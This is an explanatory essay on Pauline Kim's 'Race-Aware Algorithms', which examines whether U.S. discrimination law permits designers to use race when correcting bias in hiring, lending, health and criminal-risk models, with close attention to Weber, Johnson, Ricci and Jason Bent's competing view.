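# Pauline Kim's "Race-Aware Algorithms" and the legality of correcting algorithmic bias

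## The legal question and Kim's starting point

Predictive algorithms are computer models that use patterns in past records to estimate something about a new person, such as how well an applicant would do a job or whether a borrower would repay a loan. American employers, lenders, hospitals and criminal courts rely on them, and researchers have found many whose results differ by race. One early program for screening medical school applicants disadvantaged women and racial minorities because it reproduced a selection panel's past choices.

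Deleting race from the data does not eliminate algorithmic bias. Pauline Kim, an employment law scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, starts from this premise in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (*California Law Review*, 2022), and reports that computer scientists agree on it even though they disagree about how to define fairness. American housing remains segregated, so a zip code reveals a lot about a resident's race. Any rich dataset contains other such stand-ins for race, some of which work only in combination. Designers can't simply delete the stand-ins too, because nobody can identify all of them by intuition and some bear on what the model has to predict. Kim also cites work by Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess, who found that excluding characteristics such as race from mortgage data increased the gaps in pricing. Designers who want to find and correct a racial disparity therefore have to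 look at race, both when they check whether their records represent everyone and when they audit the finished model.

American law forbids treating people worse because of their race, and it protects white people as well as Black people. If designers consider race to keep a model from being biased against Black applicants, have they discriminated against white ones? Kim answers that it depends on when and how they consider race, and that many corrections are not discrimination.

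Kim uses "race-aware algorithm" to mean a model whose designers considered race while building it, whether or not the model receives race as an input. She concedes that the phrase is a misnomer, since computers aren't aware of anything. She uses "bias" for any racially unequal result, whatever its cause, so debiasing includes both repairing faulty data and adjusting a prediction that is accurate only because society is unequal. For example, a lender's model may correctly predict more defaults among Black borrowers who earn less because other people discriminated against them. Kim leaves open whether relying on such a prediction is fair and asks what the lender may lawfully do about it.

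### Discrimination under Title VII and the Constitution

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination, applies to both private and public employers. One of the two kinds of claim it supports is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race or another protected trait. Lawyers often call this intentional discrimination. A plaintiff can prove it by showing that race was either a but-for cause of the decision, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it, or a motivating factor, meaning one reason among several. Proving that race was a motivating factor makes the employer liable, but the employer avoids damages if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

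Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, and it requires no proof of intent. The plaintiff must show that the practice screens out, for example, significantly more Black than white applicants. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. A hiring model can easily produce such a gap without anyone intending it. Employers thus have a legal reason to reduce the disparity, but they risk liability for doing so if it counts as disparate treatment.

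The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits how the government may treat people differently, including by race. It does not apply to private firms, and it provides no remedy for disparate impact. Courts apply strict scrutiny whenever the government classifies individuals by race to decide how to treat them, which means the classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard applies even if the purpose is benign, and regardless of which race benefits. A government body may not justify a classification as a remedy for discrimination by society at large, although the Supreme Court has accepted remedies for a body's own past discrimination.

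### Weber and Johnson

Some disparate treatment is nevertheless lawful under Title VII, because the U.S. Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The case arose at a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Gramercy, Louisiana. Kaiser had hired only experienced craftworkers, and craft unions had long excluded Black workers. As a result, only 5 of the plant's 273 skilled craftworkers (1.83%) were Black, compared with about 39% of the local workforce. In 1974 Kaiser and the union agreed to train production workers for craft jobs. They chose trainees by seniority but reserved at least half the places for Black workers until the share of Black craftworkers roughly matched the local workforce. The first trainees were seven Black and six white workers. Brian Weber, a white worker who had been rejected for the program, sued on behalf of white employees with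 more seniority than some of the Black trainees.

A literal reading of Title VII supported Weber, and the justices conceded that his argument had force, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to two. Congress had written that nothing in Title VII should "require" employers to give preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance, not "require or permit". From that wording, and from the law's purpose of opening closed occupations to Black workers, the majority inferred that employers could adopt some such plans voluntarily. Kaiser's plan was lawful because it was designed to end an old pattern of segregation and did not unnecessarily harm white workers. Kaiser dismissed nobody to make room, white workers could still enter the training, and the preference was temporary. The Court declined to specify in detail which other plans would be lawful.

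Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the approach to sex in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county agency had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs. It promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. The agency's plan let managers consider sex as one factor when choosing among qualified candidates. The Court upheld the plan because it addressed a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category, set no positions aside and upset no firm expectation, since the director could have chosen any of seven eligible candidates. These conditions make up the Weber-Johnson test. The agency did not have to prove that it had itself discriminated in the past.

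### Two questions in order

Kim separates two questions. The first is whether a particular use of race is discrimination at all, which depends on whether it caused disparate treatment under Title VII or applied a racial classification under the Equal Protection Clause. The second is whether affirmative action doctrine justifies that use, and it arises only if the answer to the first is yes. Kim disagrees with scholars, chiefly Jason Bent and the coauthors Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who wanted to defend race-aware algorithms and went straight to the second question.

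Suppose a white applicant sues an employer after a race-aware algorithm scores him too low for an interview. Kim would first require him to show that he lost the interview because of his race. If he cannot, the case ends, and the employer does not have to discuss the history of segregation in that occupation. If the analysis starts with affirmative action instead, the employer has already conceded discrimination and must show that its model meets the Weber-Johnson test. Kim describes this as a heavy burden of justification that makes the model presumptively unlawful, and she expects it to deter some employers from examining their algorithms.

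That description needs a correction for Title VII. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court left the burden of proof with the plaintiff throughout. Once the plaintiff shows that the employer took race or sex into account, the employer need only offer a nondiscriminatory reason, such as an affirmative action plan. The plaintiff must then prove the plan invalid. The employer's difficulty is that the test requires a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category. A company that finds its model underrating Black applicants for a job that was never segregated cannot point to one, however clear the model's fault. Public bodies are worse off, because the Constitution requires them to justify a racial classification themselves, and Kim notes that they have rarely succeeded. Her ordering of the questions therefore matters most for government.

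Kim also objects to the affirmative action label because, she argues, calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected model treated everyone fairly. In her view, the label fits criminal justice especially badly, because jail is not a scarce good that groups compete for, and a fairer risk score for Black defendants does not deprive white defendants of anything.

### What the law already permits

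All of this depends on the premise that people can deliberately consider race without discriminating in the legal sense. Kim cites a good deal of legal authority for that premise, but its weight varies widely.

The clearest holding Kim cites concerns recruitment. In the early 1990s, three federal judges in Iowa advertised nationally for a chief probation officer after a court administrator's office urged them to seek a diverse pool. They appointed a woman from Minnesota. David Duffy, an internal candidate, sued and cited the recruitment effort as evidence that the judges had preferred her for her sex. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (Magill 1997), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument, holding that seeking out minority and female applicants "does not constitute discrimination" and that having to compete against a larger pool is no legal injury. However, the case concerned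 sex rather than race. Duffy also sued under the Fifth Amendment because Title VII did not cover his claim, although the court used Title VII's method of proof. For race, Kim cites *Rogers v. Haley* (2006), in which a federal trial court in Alabama dismissed a white prison officer's complaint that wider advertising had brought in Black competitors. She also cites appeals court decisions holding that an employer's diversity policy does not prove discrimination unless the plaintiff connects it to his own rejection.

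She draws a broader rule from these cases, that employers may change their procedures for reasons of racial fairness as long as they do not decide about any individual because of race. This rule goes further beyond the cases than it appears to. Advertising changes who competes, and the judges in Iowa then compared the finalists on their merits, whereas changing a model can change how the same competitors are ranked.

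Her best constitutional precedent is *Rothe Development v. Department of Defense* (2016), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The case concerned a Small Business Administration program that helps disadvantaged firms compete for federal contracts. Congress had opened the program to owners who had suffered racial or ethnic prejudice or cultural bias, but the statute did not presume that members of any group qualified. The court held that Congress had been conscious of race but had not classified anyone by it, so it applied rational basis review, the most lenient constitutional test. The court also required that the policy be free of a discriminatory purpose. An opponent of debiasing would argue that it fails this requirement, because the designer changes the model for the sake of the racial result.

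Supreme Court majorities have made a similar distinction for electoral districts. Strict scrutiny applies if race was the predominant factor in drawing them, but not merely because a legislature pursuing a partisan aim knew that the most loyal Democratic voters were Black. Kim takes this as further proof that awareness of race is not enough to trigger strict scrutiny. But the rule also poses a difficulty for her, because a district boundary can draw strict scrutiny if race drove the choice, even though it attaches no racial label to any individual voter.

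Justice Anthony Kennedy stated Kim's distinction most plainly, but he did so in a concurrence. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Court struck down two school districts' plans for assigning pupils by race. Kennedy agreed with the result but listed measures school boards could still take to bring students of different races together, such as choosing sites for new schools and drawing attendance zones with neighborhood demographics in mind. He thought it "unlikely" that courts would need to apply strict scrutiny to any of them. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015) he wrote for the majority, which gives his words more standing, but the case decided only that plaintiffs may bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. His comment that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing policy was not part of that holding. It was also narrower than the body of Kim's article suggests, because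 the full sentence, which she quotes in a footnote, is about housing authorities that foster diversity "with race-neutral tools".

The Texas top ten percent plan may be the most suggestive example, but it is even weaker authority. After a court barred the state's public universities from considering race in admissions, the legislature guaranteed a place to everyone in the top tenth of a Texas high school class. Because many Texas schools were segregated, the plan led to the admission of more Black and Hispanic students than test scores alone would have, and legislators adopted it for that reason. In *Fisher v. University of Texas*, the Supreme Court reviewed the university's use of race in filling its remaining places. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting at an earlier stage of the case, observed that race consciousness had driven the percentage plan too. The majority showed no concern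 about this, and Kim infers that the plan raised no constitutional problem. But the plan was not in dispute, so the majority's silence does not establish that it was constitutional.

The closest precedent for debiasing an algorithm is a footnote in Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Bakke* (1978), the case in which the Court struck down a medical school's reservation of 16 places in 100 for minority applicants. Powell wrote that if a school considered race only to cure "established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance", one could argue that there was no preference at all. The argument for debiasing a model is nearly the same, but Powell raised his only as a possibility and did not rule on it.

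The Supreme Court has never defined a racial classification. Kim infers a definition from the plans that the justices have subjected to strict scrutiny, such as the reserved places in Bakke and the fixed shares of public contracts that some governments set aside for minority-owned firms. She argues that officials in those cases applied race to individuals mechanically and in a way that consistently advantaged one group. Deborah Hellman counts the census and police descriptions of suspects as racial classifications that escape strict scrutiny, whereas Kim says that they are not classifications. Both conclude that strict scrutiny does not apply to these practices. But a test that depends on whether a designer has "classified" anyone is uncertain, because the meaning of the word is uncertain.

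Kim bases her argument on the doctrine as it stood in 2022, when *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* was still pending. She takes the justices at their word, without defending rulings that many scholars of race reject. She considers only race because American courts review racial classifications most strictly; they apply a milder test to sex classifications and no heightened test to those based on age or disability. She doesn't recommend any method, since a lawful correction may still reduce accuracy or hurt the people it should help, and she leaves that choice to policymakers and the public. She acknowledges that no court had yet ruled on the exact point, so she has to argue that any particular technique is legal by analogy from job advertisements, school sites and contracting rules.

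## Which bias-reduction methods Kim considers lawful

Suppose a company wants a model to rank applicants for its sales jobs. A computer cannot carry out an instruction as vague as "pick good employees", so the designers have to decide exactly what to predict, which past records to use and which facts about an applicant the model will receive. They choose a type of model, train it on some of the records and test it on the rest, usually making adjustments and repeating the process several times. Once the company is using the model, they need to check that it still works.

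The designers could consider race at any of these steps, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* sorts the methods by when and how they use it. Kim considers it lawful to change what the model predicts or to repair its data. She thinks forcing the results to match each group's share of the population is probably unlawful. She finds the law uncertain on methods that use race during training, and on many that give the model an applicant's race.

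### Choosing what to predict

A model's target is the quantity it predicts. The sales company could choose gross sales, years on the job or supervisors' ratings, and each would rank different applicants at the top. If one target produces a large racial gap, the designers can switch to another. Kim considers this clearly lawful because the designers make the choice once for everyone and do not decide about any individual based on race.

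Kim's main example comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that health systems used to find patients for a program of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Race was not an input to the model. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year, on the assumption that the costliest patients need the most care. They studied the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

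The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' biases all reduce the care that Black patients receive. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

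To measure how this gap in health affected the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not propose this procedure as a remedy. A hospital that used it to enroll real patients would be choosing them partly by race.

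In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models to predict different targets, again without race, using two thirds of the patients and testing on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was better than the cost model at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

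The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This correction fits Kim's category well. The researchers used race only to find the fault and check the repair, and the new target also made sense apart from race, because the program exists to help sick people. The sales company may have no such reason for its choice. Its designers might try a dozen targets and keep the one with the smallest racial gap, even if it describes the job no better than the others. Kim's reasoning would still cover that choice, since no applicant's race affects his own score. But an opponent could plausibly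 say that the designers chose the target for its racial result, and the designers could not reply that they were fixing a mistake.

### Repairing the data

The company's records might include supervisors' ratings, with Black salespeople rated lower than white colleagues who sold just as much. If the designers drop the ratings, white applicants may do worse, but Kim argues that they are not entitled to a model that gives them an unfair advantage. She considers dropping them race-conscious but not discriminatory.

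The records may also include too few Black employees for the model to predict well for Black applicants. The designers can collect more data or oversample, which means giving the smaller group's records a larger share of the training data. This involves selecting records by race, but Kim argues that it creates no suspect racial classification, because the company does not rely on race when it decides about a particular applicant and because the step is not a mechanical preference for one group. Her case is also stronger because the designers are sorting the records of past employees, who gain or lose nothing by it.

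Both arguments are strongest when something other than the racial gap shows that the data are faulty. Kim cites Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho, who used scores from routine food safety inspections to test the accuracy of customers' restaurant reviews and found bias against Asian restaurants. The sales company can compare ratings with sales. An employer whose only record of performance is the ratings can see that Black employees score lower, but it cannot easily prove that the ratings are wrong. If it drops the ratings anyway, it is not correcting the "established inaccuracies" that Justice Powell wrote about in *Bakke*.

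### Choosing features and training the model

A hiring model can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the job. Kim mentions one that associated good performance with being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. If the designers find that such a feature contributes to a racial gap, she thinks they may lawfully remove it, much as an employer may drop a pointless requirement from a job advertisement. She thinks the designer of a model that predicts reoffending may also leave out whether a defendant's relatives have criminal records, because the defendant has no control over that.

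Designers can also automate the work with software that removes features correlated with race until the gap is small enough, or that imposes a fairness constraint during training. Both methods use race in training but do not give the finished model an applicant's race. Computer scientists call this a disparate learning process. Several companies advertise that their screening tools work this way, and some legal scholars have recommended the approach as a way to reduce bias without committing disparate treatment.

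Kim accepts the line between training and prediction as a reasonable start, but not as decisive. An employer could use racial data to find close stand-ins for Black applicants and train a model to reject people who have them. That would be disparate treatment even though the model never received anyone's race. When an employer instead wants to reduce a racial gap, Kim calls the law "quite uncertain." She suggests that a model is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it appears designed to produce proportional results regardless of other considerations. It is easier to defend if its designers can give a substantive reason for each change, such as that a feature was unreliable or reflected past discrimination.

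Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the main technical objection in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, where they argue that a disparate learning process can amount to unequal treatment through proxies. Let *z* be an applicant's race and *x* the applicant's other features. If race can be calculated from the other features, so that *z* = *g*(*x*), then any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses race can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which formally doesn't. Both rules give everyone the same result, so they conclude that the second should be "no less legally suspect" than the first.

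They concede that other features will rarely reveal a protected trait completely. When the features reveal it only in part, the method can hurt some of the people it should help. The researchers simulated 2,000 job applicants, among whom men had more work experience and women had longer hair. Past employers in the simulation had hired on experience alone, so they had hired more men. A disparate learning process nearly equalized the hiring rates by giving higher scores to people with long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have gotten under the old rule, while some less experienced men with long hair gained them.

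Hair length is a contrived feature, so Lipton and colleagues also used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, and the researchers introduced a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features gave only weak clues to an applicant's sex. The process turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections in the half of the records they had held back for testing. Five of those 43 applicants were women whose other characteristics resembled men's. That number is small and the bias was artificial, but the harm was of the same kind as in the simulation.

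*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. In the admissions example, the process favored applicants from subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This would disadvantage women in machine learning, so the correction could reinforce the imbalance it was meant to reduce.

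Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the protected trait openly and set a separate cutoff for each group. They prove that, if the designers know each person's true chance of success, this is the most accurate way to reach a given level of equality between groups. It also keeps the best candidates in each group ahead of others in that group. In the admissions data, the uncorrected model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The disparate learning process could raise that figure to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy fell by less than 1%. Yet separate cutoffs are among the methods that Kim considers most likely to be illegal.

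Kim treats lost accuracy and harm to members of the protected group as policy objections that do not affect legality. I think she is right about accuracy, but the hair example raises a legal problem.

Dropping lacrosse removes a factor that has no bearing on sales, while giving weight to hair length adds one only because it indicates sex. A short-haired man who loses a job this way could argue that the company treated him worse for being male. An automated process can make either kind of change, so a company that hopes to rely on Kim's second guide needs to check what the software changed and have a reason for it.

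A court that cares about form might still accept the method. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, suggests that a public employer could withhold race from its model but train it to give the same applicant similar predictions whether their neighborhood is poor and mostly minority or wealthy and mostly white. He compares this to the Texas ten percent plan. Lipton and colleagues would see little difference in substance between such a model and one that uses race.

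### Forcing proportional results

Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive outcomes at the same rate. In Kim's example, Black people are 20% of the relevant population, and the designers require that they receive 20% of the positive outcomes, or a close share, such as 17% to 23%.

Suppose that 200 Black and 800 white people apply to the sales company, which will interview 100. The model's 100 highest scorers include 12 Black applicants. To reach 17, the company has to invite five more Black applicants and turn away five white applicants who scored higher. It could also interview the top tenth of each group, 20 Black and 80 white applicants, or raise Black applicants' scores until enough of them ranked in the top 100.

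The company has a legal motive for doing this. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies check whether any group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. With 12 Black interviewees, the rates are 6% for Black applicants and 11% for white applicants, which is well short of four fifths. In this example, both groups pass only when there are 17 to 23 Black interviewees.

Kim nevertheless thinks these methods probably violate the law, because they use race to reach a fixed distribution, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly objected to quotas and racial balancing. Bent agrees that courts could easily treat a demographic parity rule as a quota. The white applicants also have a simple argument on causation, because the model had already scored everyone, and the five who lost their interviews would have kept them if the company had not adjusted the results by race.

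### The ban on race-norming

Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, is a further obstacle for employers. It forbids them to set different passing marks on "employment related tests", or to change anyone's results on them, because of race or another trait that Title VII protects. The practice is known as race-norming. In the 1980s, the Department of Labor used an aptitude test to refer people to jobs and ranked each person only against others of the same race. According to Bent, a raw score of 300 under that system might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

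The ban also covers adjustments that aim at accuracy. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters by a written exam and a field test, each worth half the total. The city finds that the written exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test only for nonwhite candidates, so it wants to count the written exam for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of a nonwhite candidate's. Someone with 80 on the written exam and 60 on the field test would score 75 if white and 65 if nonwhite. Someone with 60 on the written exam and 80 on the field test would score 65 if white and 75 if nonwhite. Neither group gains in every case, but Bent says the city would violate section 703(l), even if its plan otherwise met the Weber-Johnson test.

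It is an open question whether a predictive model counts as an "employment related test", a phrase Congress did not define. Bent argues that a model is not a test, since other parts of Title VII refer more broadly to an "employment practice", and the debates in 1991 concerned aptitude tests. He thinks an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a 3.0 high school average from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, because grades are not a test either. Kim says, more cautiously, that a model might escape the ban if it relies on past data, such as the contents of a résumé, and does not measure how applicants perform assigned tasks.

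Many models could still be treated as tests under her distinction. If the sales company has applicants complete an online exercise and feeds the results into its model, for example, it is measuring their performance on a task. Bent's appeal to history also has a weakness. Congress did not discuss machine learning in 1991, but aptitude tests were also meant to predict success at work, and a court could reasonably see a hiring model as their successor.

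### Giving the model an applicant's race

Designers can use race at prediction time without aiming for any particular proportion, by training a separate model for each group, setting different cutoffs to equalize error rates, or including race as one feature among many. Kim argues that a model may lawfully use race to help interpret other facts about a person. Many lawyers assume that all of these methods are disparate treatment, a view she calls "far too simplistic".

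Her main example concerns defendants awaiting a decision about their release. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues hypothesized that stable housing might be less useful for predicting reoffending among minorities than among white people. For example, 80% of the defendants in a set of records might be white, and unstable housing might add 12 points of risk for white defendants but only 2 for Black ones. A model without race would then add roughly the average, 10 points, to everyone with unstable housing. It would overstate the risk for Black defendants by about 8 points and understate it for white ones by about 2. A model that included race could use the right figure for each group.

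Kim gives several reasons why this need not be disparate treatment. The model does not sort people by race alone, because the effect also depends on their housing. It does not push the results toward a fixed proportion, and nobody can easily predict which group will gain overall. It may also make the predictions more accurate for everyone.

The obvious objection is that two people who are alike except for race may get different scores. If a white and a Black defendant have the same record and the same unstable housing, but the model adds 12 points for the white defendant and 2 for the Black defendant, a release cutoff between their scores would keep the white defendant in jail and send the Black defendant home. Kim answers that, to decide whether race caused the outcome, the proper comparison is with the model the designers would otherwise have built. Her other reasons show that the model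 is not a quota, but they do not rule out race as one cause, among others, of the different outcomes for these two defendants.

The objection is even stronger in hiring. Kim borrows an example from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in which one group's culture steers talented students toward engineering and another's steers them toward finance. A sales company that gave a finance degree more weight for one race than for another would be doing what the city in Bent's firefighter example wanted to do with its written exam. If the model counts as a test, section 703(l) forbids this however accurate the model is.

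Outside employment, section 703(l) does not apply, and legality depends on what courts mean by a racial classification. Under Kim's definition, a racial classification must both apply race mechanically and consistently favor one group. The housing model meets only the first requirement. She writes that only "formalist conventions" stand in the way of allowing it. But she set out to take existing doctrine at face value, and the doctrine on race is often formalist. Her argument is therefore stronger as a case for permitting such models than as a prediction that courts will permit them.

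### Monitoring the model in use

After the company starts using its model, the applicants may differ from the people in its records, and a racial gap may appear that testing did not reveal. Kim thinks the company may lawfully keep checking its results by race and change or abandon the model for future decisions, provided it does not upset legitimate expectations. New Haven upset such expectations in *Ricci v. DeStefano* when it discarded a promotion exam that firefighters had already taken.

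The company can also change how it uses the scores. It might have managers review them, although the health care study suggests that this may not correct much bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the program after doctors had considered the scores were Black. Selecting at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

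Kim also suggests a software version of the Rooney Rule, which would ensure that some members of previously disadvantaged groups get a closer look. She thinks the law probably allows employers to consider racial impact in this way. That seems right if the company lengthens its list of candidates to include them, because everyone else keeps their place, much as in the recruitment cases. But if the list has a fixed length, each person added because of race displaces someone else, and the rule starts to resemble the quotas that Kim considers unlawful.

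## Ricci v. DeStefano and the disagreement with Bent, Ho and Xiang

Kim says that a company may revise a biased model for future applicants. The main precedent against her view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city had discriminated by throwing out a test because its results differed by race.

### The New Haven exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The written part counted for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%. The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design and run the exams. To find out what the jobs involved, the firm interviewed officers, rode along with them and gave them questionnaires, oversampling minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favor white candidates. Each three-member oral exam panel included two minority assessors.

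Candidates had three months to study from a list of sources. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he spent more than $1,000 to buy the materials and have a neighbor read them onto tape, and that he studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

The city charter required officials to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers left on the list. Ten candidates could therefore compete for the eight lieutenant openings, and nine for the seven captain openings.

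| Exam | Group | Took the exam | Passed | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 10 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 7 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 2 |

None of the 27 Black candidates scored high enough for an immediate promotion, although later vacancies would have put at least three of them in contention for lieutenant. City officials feared that minority firefighters would sue for disparate impact if the results stood, while other firefighters threatened to sue if the city ignored the results. The civil service board split two to two on whether to certify the results, so the city discarded them. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

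The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Kennedy wrote that New Haven had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that this was disparate treatment however good the city's motive. An employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A racial gap is not enough, because the employer also needs strong evidence that the test was not job related or that the employer was refusing to adopt an equally valid test with less racial impact. New Haven had no strong evidence of either. The Court decided the case under Title VII alone, and Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a concurrence that it would have to face the constitutional question later.

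Kennedy wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". But once the employer has made its criteria clear, it may not throw out the results and upset candidates' "legitimate expectation not to be judged on the basis of race". This distinction leaves open whether employers may use race in the scoring itself.

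### Discarding a model and fixing one

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst suggested in 2016 that a law allowing employers to audit algorithms for bias might conflict with *Ricci*. Kim disagreed in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). In her view, *Ricci* protected particular firefighters who had prepared for a test the city had announced. Job applicants, she argued, have no right to expect an employer to keep using a particular model, so an employer that drops a biased one deprives nobody of a job they were entitled to.

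In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim supports this reading with *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013). A white candidate who missed a promotion after the city revised its exam sued, relying on *Ricci*. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected his claim, even assuming that the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. Kim also notes that the justices in *Ricci* seemed to approve of the consultants' oversampling of minority firefighters. However, the firefighters who sued in that case were defending the exam, so they had no reason to challenge how the consultants had designed it.

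Bent agreed in 2020 that New Haven could have used a different exam in the next round. He also thought the city could have reduced the racial gap by changing the weights for everyone before announcing the exam, for example to 30% written and 70% oral. But he argued that fixing a biased model with a race-aware fairness constraint is different from discarding it, because the employer then uses race in calculations that decide who gets a job.

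Bent imagines an employer that tests a hiring model on sample data, sees signs of a racial gap and tells the software to pick good employees subject to a fairness constraint. If a rejected applicant sued, he thinks she would have a prima facie case of disparate treatment, meaning enough evidence to win unless the employer can justify what it did. He reasons that the person who wrote the instruction had a motive, even though a computer has none, and that after *Ricci* a benevolent aim does not change the nature of the act.

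The opinion supports both sides in part. The Court found disparate treatment because the city had acted on the race of the high scorers, and that reason does not depend on how long the candidates had studied. But the Court also discussed the candidates' justified expectations, which Kim treats as the injury. *Maraschiello* supports Kim where an employer replaces one procedure with another that scores everyone the same way, but it does not settle whether an employer may use race in the scoring.

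### Bent's defense of fairness constraints

Like Kim, Bent wants courts to uphold these methods. He first considered the strong-basis defense from *Ricci* and doubted that it would work, especially for a model that predicts well. The employer would need strong evidence that its unconstrained model was illegal, and the model may well be legal. Software that searches past records for whatever predicts a good employee is arguably job related almost by definition. The employer also can't easily point to an equally valid alternative, since Bent assumes that any constraint reduces accuracy.

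Bent has more hope for affirmative action doctrine. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), the Second Circuit said that employers who set up procedures in advance to promote equal opportunity may have an affirmative action plan, while those who throw out results afterward must satisfy *Ricci*. The employer in Bent's example adds its constraint before it hires anyone, so he would apply the Weber-Johnson test. He thinks the constraint would meet most of that test because it closes no job to white applicants, and that only a strict demographic parity rule might need a time limit. But the test also requires a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, which many employers cannot show.

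Bent would therefore revise that requirement. An employer could instead show that its model, without the constraint, would probably produce a racial gap large enough to start a disparate impact case, without having to show that it would lose the case. He draws on work by the law professor Roberto Corrada and on guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Those guidelines allowed affirmative action in response to "potential adverse impact" from practices that an employer was still considering.

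The revision would help employers that fail the original test, but they would be asking a court to change the law, or at least to read two old precedents generously.

Kim replied in 2022 that Bent had conceded discrimination too early. Bent had written that the timing and method of a correction "may prove important", but his legal analysis considered only a generic constraint. Kim has a point, because his own list of ways to implement a constraint includes removing variables that correlate with race from the training data, a step she would often consider lawful without any special justification.

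The two sides are closer on stricter constraints than the exchange suggests. Kim also expects demographic parity to face legal problems, and she accepts affirmative action as a fallback defense. Bent suggests that an employer could compare some constraints to a very fast version of a lawful search, in which the employer tries a race-neutral method, checks the result against the four-fifths rule, and moves to the next best method if it fails. He worries that a court would call this a quota.

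### The dispute over causation

Bent thinks but-for causation should be easy to prove, at least in theory. The applicant's lawyers would obtain the employer's program and data during the lawsuit, delete the lines that impose the constraint and run the program again. If her result changed from "don't hire" to "hire", she would have unusually strong evidence that she was rejected because of the constraint. In practice, her lawsuit would have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could see the program or data.

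Kim rejects that comparison. She also rejects a simpler one, based on Justice Neil Gorsuch's advice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a model, that might mean switching only the applicant's recorded race. This test would reveal nothing about a model that does not receive race, however its designers trained it.

As with the housing model, Kim would instead compare the result with what the designers would otherwise have built. But they could have built many models, each favoring different applicants, so she concludes that no single model is the correct comparison. Computer scientists call it predictive multiplicity when several models perform equally well overall but give some individuals different results.

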